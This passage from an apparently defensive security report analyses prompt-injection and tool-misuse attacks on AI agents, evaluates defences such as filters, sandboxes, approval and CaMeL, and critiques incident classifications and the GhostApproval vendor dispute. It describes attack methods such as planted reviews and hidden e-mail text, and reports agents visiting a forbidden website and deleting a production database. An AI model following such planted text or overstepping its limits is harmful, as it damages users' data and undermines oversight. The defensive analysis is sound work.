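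In thirteen of the fourteen scenarios, attacks succeeded less often than the average. In the other, about 7.5% of attempts succeeded, which would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success in nine independent tries. An operator therefore needs to know the success rate for each of the agent's tasks, because an average can hide the vulnerable ones.

Attempts can depend on each other in other ways. An attacker who learns from each failure makes later attempts more dangerous than the first, as in the e-mail experiment. Failed attempts may also alert the victim, which helps the defender. When a single web page reaches thousands of agents running the same model, their results will tend to be similar, since text that fools one has a good chance of fooling the rest.

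Whether an attack works also depends partly on chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again, but far from all. An attacker may therefore succeed by repeating a text that has failed. Successes against every model in the competition grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

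### Whether agents will always be vulnerable

David C doubted that a complete fix was possible because a language model receives instructions and data in one sequence of tokens. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make an argument that would still apply if that problem were solved. They consider an e-mail that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The mention of approval is not an instruction, so a perfect separator of instructions from data would let it through even if the approval is false. An agent that ignores all such statements is safe from false ones, but it will also refuse refunds that the head of department did approve.

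Attacks that work through false data already exist. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates one against Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The user asked for a summary of the customer reviews on a page. One review contained text that imitated the agent's description of a button. The agent tried to click what it took for a "Read More" button but clicked "Buy Now" instead.

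Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain what such attacks have in common using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, passing on information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting. These norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions the sender may pass it on. They apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by supplying false information about one of these factors that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

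The proof compares a situation where the approval is genuine and the agent should pay with one where an attacker has forged the approval and the agent should refuse. If everything available to the agent is identical in both situations, including its memory and the results of any checks it can make, it must pay with the same probability, p, in both. It therefore wrongly pays the attacker with probability p and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. A more intelligent model would do no better, because it would still have no information to tell the two situations apart.

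The best reply is that the result holds only if two such situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that they have not proved this for every deployment. An agent that can look up the approval in the finance department's records sees different things in the two situations, so the proof no longer applies to them. Humans face the same difficulty. A clerk who has only a letter to go on can't tell a good forgery from a genuine approval, which is why companies make clerks confirm large payments by another route.

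Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian anticipate part of this. They answer that an attacker can keep inventing new contexts, while each method of verification covers only some claims, and that agents working with less supervision will meet more claims they cannot check. This is probably true, but an operator only needs to verify the claims that could trigger a harmful action, and it is much easier to list those actions than the stories an attacker might tell. Maria's agent, for example, could refuse every request in a bug report to send her settings file to a stranger. She would lose almost nothing, because honest reports hardly ever need it.

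The two errors also rarely do equal harm. If an agent wrongly withholds a refund, someone can ask again, but money sent to a thief may never be recovered. The proof leaves an operator free to choose the less harmful error, but a general assistant that handles everything in a person's inbox may make that error many times a day.

The argument shows that a better model alone won't solve the problem, but not that every agent must remain exploitable in ways that matter. OpenAI seems to accept the first point. In December it admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

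### Training and filters

Developers try to prevent manipulation by training models to resist it and by adding filters to detect it. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests that training has helped, but it can also make models behave worse in some situations. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model with extra training against prompt injection. When an e-mail falsely claimed permission, SecAlign sent an unauthorised reply 88.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for ordinary Llama. In another test, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign reported only 54.6% of the suspicious messages to the user, while ordinary Llama reported 89.8%.

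Filters that read only the incoming text have trouble with attacks that look like normal business. The same researchers tested two of Meta's filters on pairs of e-mails that differed in only one clause, which was a false claim of permission in one e-mail and a harmless request in the other. The filters did about as well as guessing. A filter that isn't given the user's request can't check what the user permitted.

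Malicious tool descriptions cause similar difficulty. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner, which searches descriptions for suspicious patterns, caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly rejected 7.2% of harmless descriptions. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, added a filter to two older models. Attack success fell from 99.7% to 84.4% with GPT-4o but rose slightly with Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 98.0% to 99.8%. They also saw some agents notice the damage afterwards and repair it without being asked, which may restore a deleted file but cannot recover a password already sent to an attacker.

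Anthropic got much better results with two layers of safeguards. One inspects what tools return before the model acts on it, and the other blocks outgoing tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic tested them on browser tasks in 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. With extended reasoning on, the two layers cut the attack success rate from 3.70% to zero for Opus 5, and from 31.5% to 0.08% for the older, weaker Opus 4.8.

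The Decoder's headline, that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers, overstates this evidence. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts would be unsurprising even if the true rate were 0.2%, and the attacks came from one group of testers. An e-mail with a forged approval might pass both layers for the same reason, since it contains no obvious instruction and leads to an ordinary reply, although Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat each layer independently. Anthropic also does not report in this comparison how many legitimate actions the safeguards blocked, so how much they hinder users is unknown.

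### Fewer tools

The remaining measures limit the damage if the model complies. There is less evidence on them. In the research literature, Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 pairings of a particular attack with a safeguard meant to counter it. Researchers had directly assessed only 278 (42%) and seldom found strong protection.

The simplest restriction is to remove tools, because a model can't call a tool that the application doesn't offer. AgentDojo tested a defense in which the model chooses the tools that the user's task requires before it reads any outside content, and can then use only those. About 7% of attacks still succeeded. The defense worked because many of the users' tasks needed only tools that read data, while the attacks needed tools that send or change something.

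That result comes from fixed attacks on a 2024 model, but the protection doesn't depend much on the model's judgement once the choice of tools is final. The method can't block an attack that needs only the tools required for the user's task, as was the case in 17% of AgentDojo's test cases. It also fails on tasks where the agent learns only halfway through which tools it needs.

Shaikh and Montaruli found a similar effect in AG2, one of the frameworks they tested. Attacks on it succeeded only 4.6% of the time, which they attribute to constraints on how AG2 executes tools rather than to any intended defence. They did not compare how many ordinary tasks each framework could complete, so the same constraints may also limit what people can use AG2 to do.

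Removing a tool that the task never needed, such as the command line Cline gave its issue bot, doesn't stop an agent from doing its job. Removing other tools from a coding agent does little to limit damage if the agent keeps the command line, which can do the work of most of them.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox lets the agent keep its tools but limits what they can reach, and an attacker can't remove those limits by persuading the agent. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 describes two incidents, neither involving an attacker, that show how a sandbox differs from an instruction. Opus 5 once used a command-line program to open a website although its instructions forbade this. An earlier version of the model tried to reach the web from inside a sandbox but failed.

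The sandbox's protection is hard to express as a single figure. The three-run test by Huang and colleagues cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because it counted a case as confirmed only if the sandbox stopped the leak. It is also unclear how much the sandbox interferes with normal work, because making one harmless call per tool is much easier than finishing a day's programming. A user who has to widen the limits every time a build fails will end up with a sandbox that stops very little.

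A sandbox also can't protect the resources it must let an agent use. An agent allowed to edit a project can plant a flaw in it, and one allowed to read a customer list can leak the list if it has any way to send data out.

Network limits close some of those ways out without relying on the model's judgement. But none of the tests described here ran the same attacks with and without a network limit, so there is no measured rate to compare with the one for fewer tools.

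How much network limits hinder an agent depends on its work. An agent that sorts files on one machine may need no connection, while one that researches a topic on the web can hardly work from a short list of permitted sites. Attackers can still use the services that the list has to permit, as they did in the leaks from Copilot and Cowork. Network limits also don't stop an agent from deleting or altering files.

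### Human approval

Approval brings in a person who knows what the user wanted, which no filter or sandbox does. OpenAI tested a version of this in simulated workplaces with a policy that tells the model when to stop and ask, for example before a purchase. With the policy, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks that ended in an unintended harmful outcome fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. For Astra, which made far fewer mistakes without the policy, the overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data leaks did not fall.

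These tests used confusing instructions and complicated permissions, not text planted by attackers. The policy might protect less under attack because it reaches the model as text, and a manipulated model can fail to ask the user before a purchase. An application that intercepts every purchase and asks the user itself doesn't have this weakness.

A clear statement from the user can also help. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, a colleague's e-mail contained requests for a permitted task and for a message to an outsider that the agent was not allowed to send. No attacker was involved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of scenarios, but in only 12% when the user had said that messages to outsiders needed approval. The same statement reduced the rate from 34% to zero for GPT-5.4 and from 6% to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the agents still completed the permitted task in nearly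 all cases. The researchers warn that agents may refuse useful work if users draw such boundaries too tightly.

The main weakness of user approval is that the request may describe the action incorrectly. Suppose an agent has mistaken a "Buy Now" button for "Read More". A confirmation that repeats the agent's description would ask the user to approve a click on "Read More", and most people would agree. The application therefore has to take the description from the page itself. Because of approval fatigue, it also makes sense to ask only about actions that are rare and hard to undo.

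### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A more ambitious approach is to build the agent so that text from outside can't choose its actions. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It divides the work among two models and an ordinary program:

1. *The plan.* One model sees the user's request but none of the outside content. It writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent will call and in what order.
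2. *The reading.* A second model reads the untrusted text and picks out what the plan needs, such as a date or an address. It has no tools.
3. *The checks.* An ordinary program carries out the plan and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call it applies rules, for example that a private document may go only to people who already have access to it.

If Maria's agent had worked this way, the plan for her request would have been to fetch the newest report, summarise it and show her the summary. The stranger's paragraph could have spoiled the summary, but it couldn't have added a step that opened her settings file. This protection doesn't depend on the second model recognising the attack, so it also holds against adaptive attackers, as long as the rules and the program that applies them are sound.

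Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, where it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. Losing about one in twelve of the tasks an agent could otherwise finish is a modest loss for a company that handles sensitive data. AgentDojo's tasks are fairly short and predictable, though, and the loss would probably be greater in work where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

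Some attacks stay within the plan. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the plan includes a payment, and the invoice supplies the account number. An attacker who alters the invoice can redirect the money unless a rule checks the account against a trusted list. Someone has to write such rules, and when they don't settle whether to allow an action, the agent has to ask the user, which brings back approval fatigue.

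Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that isolation of this kind also blocks legitimate work. A user who tells an agent to handle the day's e-mail wants the e-mails to influence what it does, and a programmer who asks an agent to fix whatever a bug report describes wants the report to influence it too. The objection is strongest for open-ended assistants and much weaker for a bot that follows the same steps every time, such as one that labels bug reports.

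Coding agents pose a further problem that CaMeL alone can't solve. Even when the plan to run a project's tests comes entirely from the user, a stranger may have written the tests. CaMeL controls which tools the agent calls, but only a sandbox controls what the test code does once it starts.

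## How misuse is classified and recorded

An operator choosing among these restrictions needs to know what kinds of misuse occur and how often. Public classification schemes and records can help. A scheme sorts attacks or faults into categories, while a record describes one flaw or event, such as the overwriting flaw in the Git server or the unauthorised Cline release. People easily confuse the two. A category in a well-known list doesn't show that anyone has suffered that attack, and one event may fit four categories.

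### OWASP's category for tool misuse

The category closest to capability abuse is "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", entry ASI02 in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025). The list comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes free security guidance, and "ASI" stands for its Agentic Security Initiative. OWASP released the list in December 2025 after more than a year of work, with contributions from over 100 researchers, companies and other organisations. The review board included people from the US standards institute NIST and the European Commission.

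Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the project's leaders, explains in *Agentic Security* how such misuse happens. An agent interprets a task written in ordinary language and picks its tools with few constraints, so an attacker can use planted or merely ambiguous text to influence which tool it picks or what arguments it passes. Each call stays within the agent's permissions and the organisation's rules, but together the calls destroy data or send it to an outsider.

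Sotiropoulos gives the example of an MCP tool that accepts requests such as clearing out old items and summarising the result. An attacker's text leads the agent to treat valid records as old, so the agent deletes them. It then uses e-mail or another permitted tool to send the summary and the affected data to an outsider. As in Maria's case, the tools work as designed.

### Goal, tool and authority

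In goal hijack (ASI01), the agent pursues an attacker's goal instead of the user's. Sotiropoulos illustrates it with a variant of the EchoLeak attack on Copilot. A user asks for a summary of an e-mail thread, and hidden text in the thread leads the agent to send the whole conversation and earlier attachments to an outsider.

In the deleted-records example, the agent is still clearing out old items, as the user asked, but it is wrong about which items are old. An attacker can therefore misuse a tool by corrupting a single argument without changing the agent's goal. The attack that made a browser agent click "Buy Now" instead of "Read More" worked this way.

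Many attacks fit both ASI01 and ASI02. Maria's agent took up a stranger's goal (ASI01) and pursued it with her tools (ASI02). An investigator who records only ASI01 will tend to look for ways to make the model more resistant to manipulation, while one who records only ASI02 will tend to look for ways to restrict the tools. Maria needed both protections, so it makes sense to record both labels.

Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) covers cases where an agent has authority it should not have had. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant that holds a powerful GitHub token. The token leaks to a less privileged agent when the assistant hands over a task, and an attacker then gets that agent to make a private repository public. ASI02 can apply even when the agent misuses authority it properly holds.

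Sotiropoulos calls the second agent a confused deputy, but Hardy's term fits many ASI02 attacks equally well, because in his example Tymshare had deliberately given the compiler its permissions.

Whether an attack belongs under ASI02 or ASI03 often depends on what access the user meant to grant, and few users write that down. If Maria wanted her agent to read any file on her laptop, the theft of her password is ASI02 alone. If she wanted it to read only her project, ASI03 also applies, because the tool had more authority than it should have had. Huang and colleagues faced this problem when they had to infer a file boundary for each tool they tested.

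Excessive agency, from OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models, means that a system has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task requires. Cline's issue bot had excessive agency from the day it could run commands, whether or not anyone attacked it. Excessive agency makes tool misuse more harmful, but misuse can also happen without it. For example, an agent whose job is to send e-mail needs permission to do so, and an attacker may still get it to send a message it shouldn't.

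Citations of these lists need the year because the numbering changes. Excessive agency was LLM06 in the 2025 edition but is LLM03 in the new one, according to *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026). LLM03 was supply-chain risks in 2025, so an undated record citing "LLM03" could refer to either. The names also vary. ASI01 is "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in OWASP's press release and both "Goal Hijack" and "Behavior Hijack" in Sotiropoulos's slides.

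### Misuse without an attacker

ASI02 is broader than capability abuse, which in this report requires that someone has manipulated the agent. Microsoft staff helped review the OWASP list, and Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* includes ambiguous instructions among the causes of ASI02. Snyk's training course *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation* adds flawed planning and unsafe delegation. ASI02 would therefore cover the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, although nobody had planted any text.

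In *OWASP ASI02*, Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues describe an AI agent at the restaurant chain Taco Bell that ordered 18,000 glasses of water in one session. They stress that nobody had hacked the agent, and they class the case as "loop amplification", OWASP's term for an agent that keeps repeating a tool call.

The broad definition suits people who build defences. A limit on how many records an agent may delete in an hour helps whether the agent has followed planted text or misunderstood its user. The definition is much less useful for counting attacks, because a total for ASI02 would also include mistakes.

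Mistakes can also be classified in different categories. Sotiropoulos describes an agent at the software company Replit that invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database, and he places the case under ASI10, rogue agents. Aviatrix's *Living off the Agent*, an article by a network security company, lists a deleted production database as a typical consequence of ASI02. Both choices are reasonable, since the agent departed from its task and used a legitimate tool to do so. A record should therefore state separately whether there was an attacker, because readers can't tell from the category number.

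### Other catalogues

MITRE, the organisation behind many of the CVE records, also keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS divides an attack into steps, with separate entries for getting an agent to call a tool and for sending data out through such a call. SAFE-MCP is a similar catalogue for MCP. Its closest entry, SAFE-T1104 (over-privileged tool abuse), requires the misused tool to have too much authority, which OWASP's category does not.

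Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, divide threats to MCP into 38 categories, none of which covers capability abuse as a whole. Maria's case would need at least four of them:

- MCP-20 for the instruction hidden in the bug report
- MCP-05 for a reading tool with more access than it needed
- MCP-17 for the chain of two harmless tools
- MCP-24 for the password that left through a tool call

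A fifth entry, MCP-23 on approval fatigue, would cover her ticking the box to stop the questions. MCP-04 has "Confused Deputy" in its name but mainly uses the term in the narrower sense of MCP's own security guidance.

These finer divisions help a developer choose a fix. Shen and colleagues group their categories by the countermeasure each needs. They recommend that the application isolate outside content to counter planted text and enforce rules on tool calls to counter excessive permissions. A developer who knows only that an attack was "tool misuse" would still have to work out which problem to fix first.

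Shen and colleagues kept a category only if they found documented evidence that the attack had worked, but they accepted laboratory demonstrations, so inclusion among the 38 categories doesn't show that criminals use the attack. For some categories, the evidence is hard to see. The only primary source listed for MCP-22 and MCP-23, which cover user approval, is OWASP's list, which is another classification.

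The labels also need checking. Shen and colleagues classify MCP-08, which covers file tools that reach outside their permitted folder, only as an information disclosure threat. But two of their three example attacks for this category alter or delete files, as Cyata's attacks on the Git server did.

MITRE's older list of software weaknesses, the CWE, wasn't written with agents in mind, but its entry CWE-267 describes Maria's reading tool well. It covers a privilege that can lead to unintended unsafe actions "even when it is assigned to the correct entity". The entry is too general for a developer to know from it what to change. The CVE records for the Git server instead cite narrower weaknesses, such as failing to keep a path inside a permitted folder, which point almost directly to the repair.

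MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, CAPEC, also has an entry called Functionality Misuse, which lists two prerequisites. The target must lack safeguards against the misuse of authorised actions, as Maria's agent does. The attacker must also be able to interact with the application directly, which the stranger who posted the bug report could not do. Read strictly, the entry therefore covers direct but not indirect prompt injection.

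### Severity scores

A CVE record usually includes a severity score from 0 to 10. The standard scoring system, CVSS, calculates it from fixed questions about one flaw, including whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, what privileges they need beforehand, and what they could read, change or disable.

Secondary reports often give different CVSS severity scores for the same flaw, though each score may be copied correctly. Versions 3 and 4 of CVSS can produce different scores from the same facts, and a vendor and a public database may assess the flaw differently. A score is hard to interpret without knowing the CVSS version and who assigned it, and the original record or advisory is the best place to find both.

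In those original sources, the Git server's staging flaw scores 6.4 and Claude Code's permitted-website flaw 6.0, both medium, while Google gave Gemini CLI's workflow flaw 10.0. Each score describes one flaw, so the scores are not a sound basis for ranking the three products. A Git server flaw's score also stays the same when a user installs a file-writing tool alongside the server, although Cyata showed that this combination could let an attacker run a program.

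CVSS has no field for attack success rate. Two agents with the same flaw can receive the same score even if one follows planted instructions in half of all attempts and the other in one attempt out of 200. To judge how likely an attack is to succeed, an operator also has to look at tests of the model.

### Three cases in the public records

The Git server, Nx and Cline cases have left quite different traces in the public records:

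| Case | Record | What it covers | Evidence of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git server | CVE-2025-68143, CVE-2025-68144 and CVE-2025-68145 | Three coding faults and their fixes | CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 18 December 2025 |
| Git server | CVE-2026-27735 | The later flaw in the staging tool | CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 26 February 2026 |
| Git server | OECD monitor | The three faults found by Cyata, as an "AI incident" | Names no actual attack |
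| Nx | Maintainers' GitHub advisory | The malicious releases and the workflow flaw behind them | A real attack on users |
| Nx | AI Incident Database, incident 1210 | The malicious packages' use of AI assistants | A real attack on users |
| Cline | GitHub advisory GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7 | The unauthorised version 2.3.0 | A real release that users installed |
| Cline | AI Incident Database | The release, with Cline's statement about user data | A real release that users installed |

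The records differ largely because they serve different purposes. CVE entries and GitHub advisories help people check whether they have a dangerous version and what to replace it with. They can do this without mentioning prompt injection, and the Git server's CVE entries don't mention it. The OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database collect reports of harm for researchers and policymakers, who care more about an AI system's role than about version numbers.

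The AI Incident Database relies on other people's articles. The Nx packages "Reportedly Weaponize AI Coding Agents", according to the database's suitably cautious title for the case. One report filed under the case is a full copy of Snyk's article, including the attacker's prompts and parts of the malicious code.

Copying an article also copies its errors. For example, Snyk's text says a check lets the malware run on macOS, Windows and Linux, but the code printed below it makes the program stop on Windows. A reader who relied on the text would include Windows users among the possible victims.

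In the same article, Snyk reports an estimate that Claude Code wrote the flawed workflow through which the attacker obtained the publishing token. If that is right, an AI tool helped create the flaw as well as search the victims' files. But Snyk doesn't say who made the estimate or how, and a programmer could easily have made the same mistake without help. A careful record would therefore list AI's role in creating the flaw as a possibility.

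### Why a repaired flaw became an "AI incident"

The OECD monitor's entry on the Git server is titled *Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Git MCP Server Enable Code Execution*. AI software wrote both the summary and the explanation of the event's classification. The OECD warns readers on the page not to report its contents as official OECD views.

The monitor separates incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. According to the explanation, the flaws let attackers run code, delete files and expose private data, which would harm property and communities. Researchers had confirmed the flaws and developers had fixed them. The software treated this as evidence that "the harm is realized or imminent" and classified the case as an "incident".

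The inference is wrong because confirming a flaw shows that an attack would work, not that anyone has carried one out. Fixing the flaw also makes harm less likely. The phrase "realized or imminent" removes the distinction the monitor is supposed to make, since harm that is only imminent belongs under "hazard". Neither Cyata's report nor the entry lists any victims.

Attacks of this kind are hard to detect, so somebody may have used the flaws without anyone noticing. That possibility is a good reason to record real use as unknown, but it isn't evidence that harm occurred. If it were enough to justify the label "incident", nearly every serious software flaw would qualify.

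The label matters most to people who count AI incidents. In their totals, the Git server's flaws would count the same as the Nx attack, which exposed secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users. Such totals could rise over time simply because researchers were publishing more demonstrations.

### What the Cline advisory leaves out

The GitHub advisory on Cline records the unauthorised version 2.3.0 but omits its most likely cause, a prompt-injection flaw in the issue bot that probably exposed the publishing token.

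An advisory applies to a package and a range of its versions, so that software can warn anyone who has installed one of them. The issue bot ran inside Cline's own repository and no user installed it, so there was no version to warn about. Users can still rely on the advisory to check whether their copy of Cline is safe.

The Cline advisory doesn't help a team that runs a similar bot, even though the bot was probably the more widespread danger. Such a team might check its copy of Cline, find that it never installed version 2.3.0, and conclude that the case doesn't concern it. In their advisory, the Nx maintainers also explained how the attacker had used a workflow to obtain the publishing token, so other projects could check their own workflows for the same fault.

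Cline had a reason to be careful, since nobody has shown that the thief got in through the bot. But an advisory can describe a flaw and state that its role in an attack is unproven. Counts of prompt-injection attacks based on advisories will omit the Cline incident, while counts based on news headlines will include it as though the bot's role were proven.

### Six vendors and one finding

Vendors do not always agree on whether there is a flaw to record. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, reports that a malicious repository could get six coding agents to read or change files outside the user's project, in several cases after the user had approved what looked like a harmless edit inside it. The vendors responded very differently:

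| Product | Severity given by Wiz | Response by 8 July 2026 | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | High | Fixed | CVE-2026-12958 |
| Cursor | Critical | Fixed | CVE-2026-50549 |
| Google Antigravity | Critical | Fixed | Google was still deciding |
| Augment | Critical | Acknowledged the report | None listed |
| Windsurf | Critical | Acknowledged the report | None listed |
| Claude Code | Disputed | Rejected | None listed |

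Anthropic told Wiz that the case was outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. Users who start Claude Code in a folder must first confirm that they trust the folder. In Wiz's scenario, the user has done this and then approved the edit. On this view, the user is responsible for the result because he agreed to both.

There is a good argument for treating the decision to trust a folder as the security boundary. Claude Code can run a command from a trusted project's settings as soon as a session starts. An attacker who controls such a project therefore has an easier route than a misleading approval request, and fixing the request would leave that route open.

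Wiz replies that consent means little without accurate information. In its test, Claude identified in its reasoning the sensitive file that the edit would change, but the application's approval request named only the harmless-looking one. Wiz classes this as CWE-451, a user interface that misrepresents critical information. Wiz has the stronger argument about the approval request, because Claude Code would have no reason to ask about individual edits if trust in the folder settled everything. Since it does ask, the user has to be able to see which file the edit would change.

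Three of the products changed files without first getting the user's consent. Augment didn't ask the user at all. Windsurf and Amazon Q offered a way to undo the change, but only after making it. Wiz rates this as critical for Windsurf and high for Amazon Q, another sign that severity labels only loosely follow a product's behaviour.

Anthropic and Wiz also disagree about dates. Anthropic closed the report on 15 February, one day after Wiz submitted it. On 7 July it told Wiz that a warning about such files had been part of Claude Code since version 2.1.32, released on 5 February after an internal review. However, Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected. The warning may not have covered Wiz's case, or one of the version numbers may be wrong. Wiz confirms only that versions from 2.1.173 onwards warn the user before writing to sensitive files.

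Wiz supports its position by saying that most vendors treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it. Its table shows that only three of the six fixed it. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports, but this doesn't show that they agreed with them. Even agreement among most vendors wouldn't settle where a product's responsibility ends.

An early rejection is weak evidence that a flaw doesn't exist. Cyata's report on the Git server was first labelled "informative", but Anthropic later accepted it and fixed the flaws. Anthropic's ticket for Wiz's report was closed with the same label. Johann Rehberger's report of leaks through Anthropic's upload service was at first ruled out of scope, but Anthropic reversed that decision within days.

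A missing CVE is weak evidence too, because many vendors decide for themselves whether a flaw in their product gets one. On the day Wiz published, a search of the CVE list would have found GhostApproval listed for two of the six products. Even when a vendor does assign a CVE, it can come late. AWS released its fix on 27 May but did not assign a CVE until 23 June.

*GhostApproval Symlink Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Coding Assistants* (2026), from the OECD's monitor, classifies the finding as an AI incident that caused direct harm to property. It also lists harm to human or fundamental rights without explaining what that harm was. However, its summary states only that the flaw could "potentially" let an attacker run code, and Wiz reported no victims. AWS and Cursor classified the same finding as a vulnerability, while Anthropic considered it outside its threat model.

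### What a complete record needs

Most of these disagreements would be easier to resolve if records kept a few facts apart and marked each one as established, suspected or unknown. A complete record of capability abuse needs six:

1. *Entry point.* This is where the attacker's text or code came in, such as an issue title, an e-mail, a tool description or an installed package. For the Cline release, the honest entry would be "issue title, suspected".
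2. *Tool.* The record should name the legitimate function that did the harm and the kind of argument that made it harmful. The Git server's CVE entries do this well for single tools. When an attack combines several, as Cyata's did, the record has to name them all, because each may look harmless alone.
3. *Authority.* Readers need to know whose permissions the tool used and how it came to have them. The record should also state what the user approved and what the application showed him at the time. Without this, nobody can judge a dispute like the one over GhostApproval.
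4. *Effect.* What the attack changed, deleted or disclosed belongs here, separately from what it might have done. Numbers need their units, since the 4,000 downloads of Cline's unauthorised release are not 4,000 affected machines.
5. *Evidence of real use.* A demonstration by researchers, an attempted attack and a confirmed victim are different things. The answer also needs a date, since CISA's "none" for the Git server's first three flaws predates Cyata's article.
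6. *Fix.* The record should give the first safe version, its date and anything the repair leaves open, such as the two flaws that remained after the Git server's first fix. Where the attacker took a credential, as in the Cline case, the record should also state whether anyone has tested that it no longer works.
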